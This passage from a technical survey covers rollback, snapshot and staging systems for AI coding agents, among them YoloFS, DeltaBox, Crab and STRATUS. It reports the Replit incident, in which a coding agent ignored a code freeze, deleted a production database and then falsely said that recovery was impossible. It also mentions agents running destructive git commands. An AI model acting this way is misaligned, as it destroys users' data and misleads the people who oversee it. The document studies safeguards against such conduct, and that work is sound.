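The agent does see other programs' changes to files it hasn't edited, because YoloFS reads those files from the real disk. If another program updates two related files after the agent has edited one of them, the agent sees its own old copy of that one and the new version of the other. In the earlier example, `prices-old.csv` still gets its contents from the real `prices.csv`, so if a nightly job overwrites `prices.csv`, the agent's "old" prices change too.

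A simple safeguard would be to record the hash of each original file when YoloFS copies it, and to stop the commit if the real file no longer matches that hash. Until such a check exists, it seems safest to commit often and avoid editing files that the agent is working on.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, a related system with firmer rules. An agent can try several solutions in parallel, each in its own branch of the files. The first branch to commit wins, and BranchFS invalidates the others. This works well when the branches are competing attempts at one task and the user needs only one result, but it would waste a lot of work if two agents were doing different tasks in the same project.

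### TxOS and transactions in the operating system

The most thorough answer to conflicting changes is TxOS, a modified version of Linux described in *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009). TxOS can treat a series of file operations as one transaction. A program calls `sys_xbegin` to start the transaction and `sys_xend` to commit it, or `sys_xabort` to undo everything. The changes stay hidden from other programs until the commit.

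TxOS checks for conflicts while transactions are running. If two transactions use the same file and at least one writes to it, only one can commit, and TxOS aborts the other. If an ordinary program tries to change a file that a transaction is using, TxOS makes the program wait or aborts the transaction. The developer's editor might freeze temporarily, or the agent might have to start over, but neither would silently overwrite the other's work.

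One intended use of TxOS was installing software. If an installation fails, TxOS removes only its changes and keeps what other programs saved in the meantime, which restoring a disk snapshot would erase. Installing the remote login program OpenSSH this way took 10% longer than usual, a small slowdown for that protection.

An agent's session couldn't run inside such a transaction, though, because a program can't send a message outside the transaction and wait for the reply. The harness has to do that each time it calls a remote model. Wrapping only the install command wouldn't help either, because it has to download a library and TxOS doesn't support networking in transactions. The prototype handled 150 of Linux's 303 system calls, and each transaction had to fit in memory. Transactional NTFS on Windows is a narrower version of the same idea.

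YoloFS gives up the conflict checks and gains sessions that can last for hours and use the network freely. It also changes the operating system much less. TxOS needed about 8,600 lines of new kernel code and small changes to another 14,000, while YoloFS's kernel module has about 2,500 lines.

### Git, disk snapshots and OverlayFS

Most developers already have some means of recovering files. None of the common ones was designed for an agent's session, and each leaves something out:

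| Method | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Committed files in one project | Uncommitted work and files elsewhere |
| ZFS snapshot | A whole file system at one moment | A way to roll back only the agent's changes |
| Btrfs snapshot | One subvolume, a separate section of the file system | Files in subvolumes inside it |
| OverlayFS | The original files, beneath a layer of changes | Permission requests, a commit step and a history of the session |
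| Apple's local snapshots | A Mac's startup disk, about once an hour | Work saved and lost between snapshots |

With Git, the agent can change the history too. Agents have run `git reset --hard`, which throws away uncommitted edits, and `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking. Git can't recover either. YoloFS treats the `.git` folder like any other, so the damage stays in the holding area and the developer can discard it.

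ZFS and Btrfs are file systems with built-in copy-on-write snapshots, which are fast and cover every kind of file. The OpenZFS manual page *zfs-rollback* explains that a rollback discards all data changed since the snapshot, and that going back further than the latest snapshot requires destroying every newer one. An agent that went back three steps would therefore delete the record of those steps.

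An administrator can copy a single file out of a ZFS snapshot, or clone the snapshot and leave the damaged version in place for inspection. The YoloFS paper is therefore too harsh when it describes destructive rollback as the only kind that ZFS and Btrfs support. But neither file system links its snapshots to the agent's commands. Someone has to decide when to take each snapshot, and the snapshot includes every other program's changes. According to the Btrfs documentation, its snapshots also aren't recursive, so if a developer keeps a database in a subvolume within the project, a snapshot of the project doesn't contain the database's files.

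Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, automatically saves a snapshot of the startup disk about every hour and keeps it for 24 hours, according to Apple's *About Time Machine local snapshots*. If an agent wipes a folder, the developer can therefore lose up to about an hour of work. The snapshots depend on APFS, Apple's file system, and are on the same disk as the original files. Apple's *About Time Machine local snapshots on Mac* adds that macOS can remove them early if the disk needs space. The snapshots are a convenient safety net, but they are poorly suited to reviewing an agent's work.

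OverlayFS, a Linux file system widely used for containers, is the closest to YoloFS. It combines a lower folder of original files with an upper folder of changes. When a program first writes to an original file, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper folder. It records a deletion by placing a marker called a whiteout there. Deleting the upper folder undoes all the changes.

Zhong and colleagues argue that OverlayFS is slow because its upper folder mirrors the structure of the lower one. Creating a file deep inside the project means recreating all its parent folders, and renaming a folder means copying everything in it. The renaming point is true by default, but Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes an option that copies only the folder itself and records where its contents came from.

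OverlayFS handles outside changes no better than YoloFS. Brown states that nobody may change the lower files while OverlayFS is using them, and that if someone does, the results are undefined, although OverlayFS won't crash.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents could use this information, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects, each with a harmful command. The agent's task sounded routine, such as running a code formatter or cleaning up a build, but the command did more than its name suggested. For example, the formatter also deleted documentation, and a data migration emptied the project's data files.

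The damage was easier to foresee in some projects than in others. In three, the damage came from a short script that the agent could read. In five, the command called other scripts, sometimes through three or more layers. The last three used compiled programs without source code.

With YoloFS, Claude Code received a summary of the changed files after each command and could revert the changes. Although the researchers didn't tell it to look for damage, it reverted the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. For instance, when a code checker deleted two source files, Claude Code reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and undid the deletions.

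It accepted the changes in the other three:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original.
- An installer replaced two settings files with default values, including the one for passwords and keys.
- A program for repairing settings reset them.

In each case, the agent saw the changes and thought they were part of the job. The mistake is understandable, because some deployment scripts do move files and some installers do write settings. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

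Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. Copilot CLI did the same, though it asked about a different task. Gemini CLI let the damage happen in nine tasks and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex ran into its sandbox's restrictions and asked permission to run the command outside the sandbox. The request didn't show what the command would do, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

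These results are encouraging, but the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code. A deleted README is easy to notice in a list of three changes. A deleted source file would be much easier to miss in the dependency update, where installing one library can add thousands of files. The test also counted a task as passed if no damage remained, so an agent that reverted everything, including the work the user had asked for, would still pass.

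Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used YoloFS, so it's unclear how well others would do. Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate a rate. Even if they were a random sample of harmful commands, 8 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 94%.

### Fewer interruptions on routine tasks

A second test measured how often each agent interrupted the user. Each of the 112 tasks was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project, some were outside it, and others were behind a symbolic link. The test program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

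| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The difference between 99% and 98% is about one task, so YoloFS had no real effect on success. It cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half, because nothing inside the project needed approval. Codex had equally few interruptions, because its sandbox also allows changes in the project. The advantage of YoloFS over Codex is therefore that the user can undo the changes.

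The count includes only requests that hold up the agent, so it leaves out the review before a commit. Some of the user's work has moved to the end of the session. This may be an improvement, since one list of actual changes is easier to judge than many commands whose effects are unknown. But the tests didn't include people reviewing changes, and users who approve prompts without reading them might well treat the list the same way.

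The list can also be ambiguous. In a demonstration on the project's website, Zhong and colleagues run a packaging command that deletes 47 files from the source folder and creates 47 in a new release folder. A user could infer from the matching numbers that the command moved the files, but would have to open some of them to be sure.

### Speed and storage

YoloFS adds almost nothing to the time needed to read and write files that are already in the holding area. The table shows the change in speed compared with ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath, for a 1-gigabyte file:

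| Operation | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in order, from memory | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Writing in order | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Reading at random, from memory | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Writing at random | −1% | −12% | −84% |

BranchFS is slow partly because it runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, so each request has to pass from the kernel to that program and back. But this design also lets users install it without administrator rights.

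As a realistic test, Zhong and colleagues also built the Linux kernel, applied a series of changes and rebuilt it after each one. YoloFS was as fast as ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer. In a separate test, OverlayFS failed at around 50 snapshots, while YoloFS didn't slow down as the number of snapshots grew.

These figures leave out the first write to a large existing file. On ext4, YoloFS must copy the whole file before the program can change any of it. The test machine's disk read about 0.5 gigabytes per second, so copying a 1-gigabyte file would take at least two seconds. Copying a 50-gigabyte database would take at least 100 seconds and need another 50 gigabytes of space. ZFS and Btrfs copy only the blocks that change, so they are a better choice for an agent that edits large data files. Source code files are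 so small that the difference doesn't matter.

### Staging tools that developers can download

YoloFS runs only on Linux, and installing it requires administrator rights because it is a kernel module. A bug in it could crash the machine or corrupt any file the agent uses. The module is small, but it is research software, so this risk is a reason for caution.

AgentFS, from the database company Turso, is a simpler tool for Linux and macOS. The command `agentfs run claude` starts Claude Code with a separate layer for its changes, which AgentFS keeps in a database file. Turso says that writes to the working folder go to this layer, and that AgentFS blocks writes elsewhere except in folders on an approved list. Blocking outside writes is cruder than staging them, but it protects the rest of the disk.

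The agent can still read everything, however, so the developer would need a separate sandbox to protect private keys.

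## Planarian, DeltaBox and Crab: restoring an agent's whole working environment

YoloFS can restore files, but not programs that are already running. Suppose an agent is testing the shop's new library with a database server on the same machine. It runs a script that restructures the price table, the tests fail, and it restores the files to their state before the script ran. The database server is still running and has parts of the restructured table in memory. When it next saves them, it writes new data into the old files, which can corrupt the database even though every file was restored correctly.

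Restoring only the server's memory would cause the opposite problem, because the server would be working with files that had changed since the memory was saved. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that files and running processes have to be restored together.

In this case the agent could avoid the problem by stopping the server, restoring the files and starting the server again. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when restoring files alone is enough. Each action must run as a new process, finish completely and leave any data that later actions need in designated folders. No action can depend on a background service, open connection, shell session or live interpreter from an earlier one. Many bug fixes meet these conditions, but a job that involves setting up a server and then working with it usually doesn't.

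### Saving a running process

A running process has memory, which the operating system divides into small pages, as well as open files, network connections and one or more threads. Planarian, DeltaBox and Crab all use CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a Linux tool that saves this state to disk:

1. CRIU freezes the process and any others it has started, so that nothing changes during the copy.
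2. It saves the memory pages and a record of the open files, connections and threads.
3. To restore the process, it creates a new one, fills its memory from the saved pages and reopens its files.

CRIU finds the files by their paths, so the right versions have to be in place before it starts.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to keep a sandbox's saved processes and files consistent with each other. Planarian waits for running commands to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It then saves the processes with CRIU and the files with a ZFS snapshot before letting the sandbox continue. If any part fails, Planarian doesn't treat the snapshot as valid. To roll back, it stops the sandbox, restores the files and then the processes. A database server, for example, would then have memory and files from the same moment.

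Memory usually takes much longer to save than files. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a cloud server with fast disks, each ZFS snapshot of the files took no more than 22 milliseconds, even with many running at once. Saving 64 processes at the same time, each with 1 GB of memory, took 47 seconds.

The Linux kernel marks memory pages that change, so CRIU can save time by copying only the pages changed since the last checkpoint. But restoring a process marks all of its pages as changed, so the next checkpoint has to be a full copy, which slows down an agent that rolls back often. Planarian clears the marks just before the restored process starts running, while its memory still matches the saved copy. It also adjusts the saved checkpoint's recorded time, because CRIU can't build on a checkpoint older than the process. With 8 GB of memory, these changes made the first checkpoint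 after a rollback 11 times faster.

### DeltaBox: layers of files and frozen processes

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox mainly for tree search, in which an agent tries a change, tests it, and returns to an earlier point to try something else. They found that an average step changed about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the file data, so copying everything at every step was wasteful.

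For files, DeltaBox extends OverlayFS. At each snapshot, it makes the current layer of changes read-only and puts an empty layer on top:

```
after step 2      empty layer | step 2 | step 1 | original files
back to step 1    empty layer |          step 1 | original files
```

DeltaBox rolls back by switching to an earlier set of layers. Ordinary OverlayFS fixes its layers when it starts and can't switch them while a program has files open, so DeltaBox modifies it to make this possible. DeltaBox also uses a file system that copies only the changed 4 KiB blocks of a file, which avoids the slow first write to a large file that YoloFS has on ext4.

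To snapshot processes, DeltaBox uses fork, a standard Linux operation that duplicates a running process. Copy-on-write lets the two processes share any memory that neither has changed. DeltaBox makes a duplicate at each snapshot and freezes it. To roll back, it discards the current process and forks a new one from the frozen duplicate. CRIU also saves a copy to disk in the background, in case DeltaBox has to delete the duplicate to free memory.

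A fork duplicates only one thread of one process. If other threads or child processes are still running, DeltaBox relies on the CRIU copy instead. For example, it would need this slower method if the agent had started a database server.

The main test replayed tree searches on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. The searches averaged about 26 snapshots and 28 rollbacks each. The comparison systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, save a whole virtual machine. Dong and colleagues ran both on their own hardware.

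| System | Snapshot | Rollback | Time added to the model's work and the agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1–2% |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | 74–104% |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | 64–86% |

DeltaBox took 9.29 milliseconds to roll back the agent's own process from the CRIU copy. A large database server would probably take longer.

DeltaBox is faster partly because it covers less. Its snapshots include the task's code repository and the agent's processes, but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine. In the dependency update, a package that the install script placed outside the repository would still be there after a rollback. Dong and colleagues ran 61 checks on the file layers and all passed, but they didn't measure how often an agent could finish its task after a rollback.

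### Crab: deciding which steps need a snapshot

Agents spend many of their steps searching code or reading files, and these steps leave nothing new to save. The text of a command often doesn't show whether it will change anything, for the same reason that command filters miss deletions. Crab therefore uses eBPF to observe what each step does to the operating system, and saves only what has changed:

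| Example of a step | What changed | What Crab saves |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the code | Nothing | Nothing |
| Edits `package.json` | Files | A ZFS snapshot |
| Changes data that a running server keeps in memory | Processes | A CRIU checkpoint |
| Installs a server and starts it | Files and processes | Both |

Crab ignores short-lived processes that end before the step does. Each restore point combines the latest saved files with the latest saved processes, so Crab doesn't have to save a running server again just because the agent edited a file.

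When Claude Code worked on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 87% of its steps needed no snapshot, 5% needed a snapshot of files only, and 8% needed one of both files and processes. Wu and colleagues also hand-labelled 2,063 steps from another agent, and Crab missed none of the changes. But only 99 of those steps changed a process, so the true rate of missed process changes could be as high as about 3%.

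The recovery test used 100 tasks for each of three agents, all of which the agent had already successfully completed. It replayed the recorded commands, crashed the sandbox once at a random point, restored it and continued. A recovery counted as correct if the final result passed the benchmark's own test.

| What the system restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
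|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Crab's saved state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 8% to 100%, compares Crab with restoring only the conversation. For anyone who already takes file snapshots, a fairer baseline is restoring the files as well. On SWE-bench, file snapshots did as well as Crab, because the test depends mainly on the final code. Terminal-Bench tests the whole sandbox, including any servers the agent was supposed to leave running.

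Replaying recorded commands also prevents the agent from noticing that a server is missing and restarting it. In an earlier test with 50 tasks, Wu and colleagues compared replay with a live model. With only the conversation restored, the live model completed 28% of tasks and the replay completed 6%. With the files restored too, the live model did worse than the replay (34% compared with 48%), partly because its attempted repairs could cause further problems.

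These experiments test recovery from a crash, where the aim is to continue from the latest state, whereas undoing a mistake means returning to an earlier one. Wu and colleagues studied the latter using a recorded session in which Claude Code took 434 seconds to start a virtual machine, including about three minutes when a process it couldn't stop was occupying a network port. They estimate that rollback would have reduced the total to 307 seconds. They calculated this by replacing the recorded cleanup steps with rollbacks and did not run the agent again.

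### Planarian's overhead and the limits of comparison

Guo and colleagues tested Planarian on nine system administration tasks from Terminal-Bench and 16 build and configuration tasks from another benchmark, DevOps-Gym. In the Terminal-Bench tests, they replayed recorded sessions, took a snapshot after every tool call and rolled back once at the end. The alternative was to save a full copy of the processes' memory and all file changes after every call.

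| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 1% | 20% |
| DevOps-Gym | under 3% | 59% |

On the terminal tasks, Planarian spent 89% less time taking snapshots and rolling back. The difference in total time was smaller because both systems could do much of this work while the model was generating its next response.

Planarian added 1% to the running time of the terminal tasks, DeltaBox added 1–2% to its searches, and Crab added at most 1.9% in its recovery tests. These similar figures don't show that the systems are equally fast, because the tests differed. Crab's tests included a crash and recovery in every task, with up to 96 sandboxes on one machine. DeltaBox's searches each included about 28 rollbacks, while Planarian's terminal tasks each included one.

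The snapshot times aren't comparable either. DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds leaves out the CRIU copying that continues in the background, while Crab's roughly 0.7 to 1 second for process checkpoints is the time for the CRIU copying itself. Crab's 100% counts completed tasks, so it is also a different kind of result from Planarian's 89%. Guo and colleagues measured time in these tests, not whether the agent could finish its work after a rollback.

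### The cost of 200 snapshots

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and the model needs 5 seconds to respond at each one, for a total of 1,000 seconds. The snapshot times below come from the DeltaBox experiments, and the last row uses Crab's finding that only 13% of Claude Code's steps needed a snapshot.

| Policy | Calculation | Total | Compared with the model's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast snapshot after every step | 200 × 0.01083 s | 2.2 s | 0.2% |
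| Slow snapshot after every step | 200 × 1.072 s | 214 s | 21% |
| Slow snapshot only after a change | 26 × 1.072 s | 28 s | 3% |

If the system can take each snapshot while the model is responding, the agent waits only for whatever is left over:

```
extra wait per step = max(0, snapshot time − model's response time)
```

A one-second snapshot then adds no delay in this example. E2B's *Sandbox persistence* reports that pausing a sandbox on its service takes much longer, about 4 seconds per GiB of memory. Saving 2 GiB at that rate would take 8 seconds and leave the agent waiting for 3 seconds at each step, or 10 minutes over the whole job.

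This overlap requires a program that can handle the model's response during the snapshot. Crab uses a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards the agent's request and holds the reply until the snapshot is finished. DeltaBox's proxy runs inside the sandbox, but as a separate process that keeps working while DeltaBox saves the agent. In the DeltaBox tests, E2B had to pause the virtual machine the agent ran in, so the agent had to wait.

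Sharing a machine also makes snapshots slower. When Wu and colleagues ran 96 sandboxes on one server and took a full snapshot after every step, Claude Code's tasks took 3.78 times as long. Starting each task over after its crash was faster than taking these snapshots.

### What the agent remembers after a rollback

The agent's conversation with the model is separate from the files and processes in the sandbox, so a rollback can either include it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the agent's script deletes the old prices and the agent rolls back. If the conversation is rolled back too, the agent is in the same position as before and may well run the same script again. If the conversation is left unchanged, it still records that the agent created `prices-new.csv`, and the agent may try to use a file that no longer exists.

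DeltaBox restores the agent's process along with the rest of its environment, so the agent continues without any sign that a rollback happened. This is reasonable for tree search, because the search records each attempt's score separately, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that has to learn from its mistake.

After a rollback, Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a note that the rollback has happened, with a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that point. In a Mario game, an agent that could roll back this way scored 15 times as high within 100 steps as one that couldn't. Some of that gain may have come from the snapshots changing the game's timing, since the agent also scored higher with snapshots alone.

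*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The agent chooses an earlier point and writes a short summary of what it has learned. The system restores the conversation and the files to that point, then adds the summary to the conversation.

The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to satisfy together. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program told it the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. They then removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered:

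| What the agent could do, using GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without going back | 62.2% |
| Use the full AgentRewind system | 87.8% |
| Go back without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Go back without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Go back without the summary | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than never going back, probably because the agent had to work with changes it had no record of. Leaving out the summary also did more harm than good. Keeping the whole conversation was better than continuing by only about three tasks. This is some evidence against Planarian's choice to keep it, although the experiment didn't test Planarian's notes.

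In one task, the agent had to repair a library and catalogue some image files, including six deliberately damaged ones. It used a wrong setting, and the cataloguing program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued couldn't recreate the originals exactly. An agent that started again recovered them but lost its repairs to the library, and still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repairs and completed the task.

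The size of the improvement probably depends on the benchmark, which the same team built from tasks where mistakes are often hard to reverse. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agent also had a program that flagged its mistakes, whereas in the dependency update it might not find out until customers complained. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it wouldn't solve the problem with the database server.

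Some agents also keep notes between sessions. If the agent has saved a note outside the sandbox saying that the price table uses the new format, the note will survive the rollback and may mislead the agent later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on this kind of lasting state and finds that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving it than on recovering it.

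### Choosing a safe point to return to

A consistent snapshot can still be a bad place to restart, so the simple rule of going back to the latest snapshot is not always a good one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a snapshot containing a document that had already failed a check, or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) adds that saving more kinds of state doesn't guarantee a safe recovery. Suppose a malicious install script starts a background program that copies passwords, and the system then takes a snapshot. Restoring the processes would restart the program. Restoring only the files and rebooting would stop it, unless the script had also set it to run at start-up. If the agent's owner suspects an attack, returning to a snapshot from before the installation is safer, even if this loses some good work.

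### Snapshots that cloud providers sell

Planarian, DeltaBox and Crab are research systems, although Dong and colleagues have published DeltaBox's code. Developers can already rent sandboxes with simpler versions of these functions:

- **E2B** saves the files and memory of a running sandbox. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* suggests taking a snapshot before a risky operation and, if the operation fails, starting a new sandbox from it. E2B's *filesystem only snapshots* describes a lighter option that saves only the files and reboots the sandbox when the developer restores it.
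- **Modal** offers snapshots of a whole file system, a single directory or a sandbox's memory. Memory snapshots can restore running processes, according to Modal (2026). Modal's *Snapshots* gives a default retention period of 7 days for memory snapshots and 30 days for the others.
- **Tensorlake** saves only files by default. Developers can choose to include memory and running processes, according to Tensorlake.
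- **Hyperbrowser** saves memory, processes and files together, according to Hyperbrowser.
- **Novita** saves files and memory. Novita's *Sandbox Snapshot* also recommends doing this before risky work.
- **Daytona** offers snapshots containing files, packages and configuration. Daytona is adapting Crab's method in research projects, but doesn't present it as a finished product feature.

With E2B, the developer's program has to request each snapshot. If the agent runs outside the sandbox, that program also has to decide what happens to the conversation after a rollback. Restoring a full E2B snapshot would bring back the database server's memory and files together, but any program connected to the server from outside the sandbox would have to reconnect.

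## Cloud operations and databases: undoing changes outside the agent's machine

A company's live database usually runs outside the agent's sandbox, so rolling back the sandbox doesn't change it. Customers and colleagues also keep writing to the database while the agent works, so rolling back the database affects all of them.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the finished apps. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the deleted data included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

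Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing code, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings were only text, and nothing enforced them. SaaStr hadn't realized that the app used a single database for development and live data, and the agent had permission to change it. After some of its queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a July 18 post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback without the agent's help. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't say whether any recent changes were lost.

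SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but its answer may have been a wrong guess, because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. According to The Stack, that documentation described a rollback that included database changes. A user in this position should check the platform's own restore options before believing the agent.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, improvements to rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

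Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, and the published app to the production one. The two have different recovery methods:

| Method | What it restores | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | The project's files, the development database and the agent's memory | Any checkpoint the agent created |
| Point-in-time restore | The production database | Any second in the last 7 days by default |
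| Daily backup, if turned on | The production database | 7 to 28 days, depending on the plan and settings |

Checkpoint rollback doesn't affect the production database, so a user who loses live data today has to use one of the other two methods, neither of which changes the app's code. Replit says users can return the data and code to the same moment by restoring the database, rolling the code back to the matching checkpoint and publishing the app again.

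The separation would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss. It protects less well against mistakes in the code, because the code runs against the live data once the user publishes it.

### Orders placed after the mistake

Suppose the shop from the dependency update publishes a new version at 2:00, and a bug in it corrupts the price table. The developer notices at 2:40. The shop takes 30 orders a minute, so restoring the database to its state at 2:00 discards

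```
30 orders per minute × 40 minutes = 1,200 orders
```

The customers have paid, and the warehouse may already be packing their goods, but the shop no longer has a record of what they bought. After using Replit's point-in-time restore, the developer can go back further but can't return to a later point, so it would be wise to export the recent orders before restoring.

A less disruptive repair is to load the old state into a second database and copy back only the prices. This keeps the 1,200 orders, but the shop still has to decide what to do about customers who paid the wrong amount.

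Copying back old values fails when other people have changed the same values since. Say the shop had 100 kettles in stock at 2:00, the bug subtracted 100, and customers then returned 5:

```
stock now                      100 − 100 + 5  =    5
copy back the old value                          100    (loses the 5 returns)
add back what the bug removed    5 + 100      =  105    (correct)
```

The last line reverses one action instead of returning to an earlier state, so it preserves other people's changes. It requires a record of exactly what the faulty code did, which a snapshot doesn't contain.

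### Compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a general version of this approach in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga divides a long job into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

For a $40 order, the pairs might be:

| Step | Compensating action | Can the shop reverse the step? |
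|---|---|---|
| 1. Charge the customer's card | Refund $40 | The money comes back, but the statement shows both payments |
| 2. Reserve a kettle in the warehouse | Release the reservation | Yes, unless the shop has turned another customer away |
| 3. Send a confirmation by email | Send a correction | **No.** The customer may already have read it |

If the warehouse has no kettle left, step 2 fails and the shop refunds the card. The shop sends the email last, so the customer doesn't receive a misleading one. This order helps only with failures that happen before the email. If a worker finds the next morning that the reserved kettle is broken, the shop can release the reservation, refund the money and apologize, but the customer has already planned around the delivery.

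Compensating actions can go wrong too. Suppose the card company makes the refund but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and refunds the customer twice. Payment services commonly prevent this by accepting a unique reference with each request and ignoring later requests that have the same reference.

Letting a model choose the compensating action and its inputs adds another risk, since a model that supplies the wrong order number could refund the wrong customer. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using prompts to find both the compensating tool and its inputs. It seems safer for a developer to pair each tool with its compensating action in advance and have ordinary software take the order number from the log.

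That log must also survive any rollback. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's external commitments must remain traceable to the internal state that authorized them. The shop should therefore keep the log outside the database it may have to restore.

### STRATUS: undoing a failed repair

Engineers who run cloud services often have to repair them under pressure, and a wrong repair can make an outage worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system in which AI agents do this work without human approval. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, and a third plans and carries out a repair. A fourth undoes any repair that makes things worse. Software with fixed rules controls which agent runs next, and only the repair and undo agents can change the cloud service.

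STRATUS works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. An operator describes the desired state, such as "run three copies of the checkout program", and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the machines to match. This makes many changes easy to undo. Before each change, STRATUS saves the old description on a stack. To undo a repair, it restores the saved descriptions in reverse order, and Kubernetes adjusts the machines to match them.

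For some commands, there is no such description to return to. STRATUS rejects destructive commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

The rule for keeping a repair depends on a severity score:

```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × unhealthy machines

keep the repair if   severity after ≤ severity before
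otherwise            undo it
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive numbers, and the score is infinite if the whole system is down. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these repairs:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Final severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 11 |
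| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

A repair may temporarily make things worse, as an upgrade does when it stops the old program before starting the new one. Judging each command separately would rule out many good repairs.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting value. The proof is short. Every repair either finishes with the same or lower severity, or returns the system to its state before the repair. Reading logs changes nothing. Any sequence of these steps therefore ends no higher than it began. The proof needs three assumptions:

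- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly.
- A repair contains a limited number of commands, which STRATUS sets at 20.

Exact undo is the hardest of these to achieve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside services may need more than a rollback. If a repair script changed the shop's prices, restoring the Kubernetes description wouldn't change them back.

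The proof also assumes that only the agents' commands change the system. In a real outage, traffic may rise or another machine may fail during the repair, and undoing the repair can't reverse that. A human engineer working on the same problem can also change the system, because the agents' lock doesn't apply to people.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what customers experience while a repair is running. With the faulty version in the table, severity reached 30 before STRATUS undid the change, and any orders that failed in the meantime stay failed. The score doesn't count lost data, so a repair that cleared every alert by deleting the customer records would pass unless the rules against destructive commands blocked it.

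### Tests with 2024 models

Undoing failed repairs made a large difference in the tests. Chen and colleagues gave STRATUS, with the model GPT-4o, 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, then repeated the test without some of its abilities:

| What STRATUS could do | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair and try another | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |
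| Try another without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Make one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |

Retrying alone solved only one more problem than a single attempt, which suggests that failed repairs often left the system harder to fix. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13 problems in less than a third of STRATUS's time.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. This result is less convincing because in eight of the problems, restarting the failed programs was enough to clear the benchmark's artificial faults. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work for real faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

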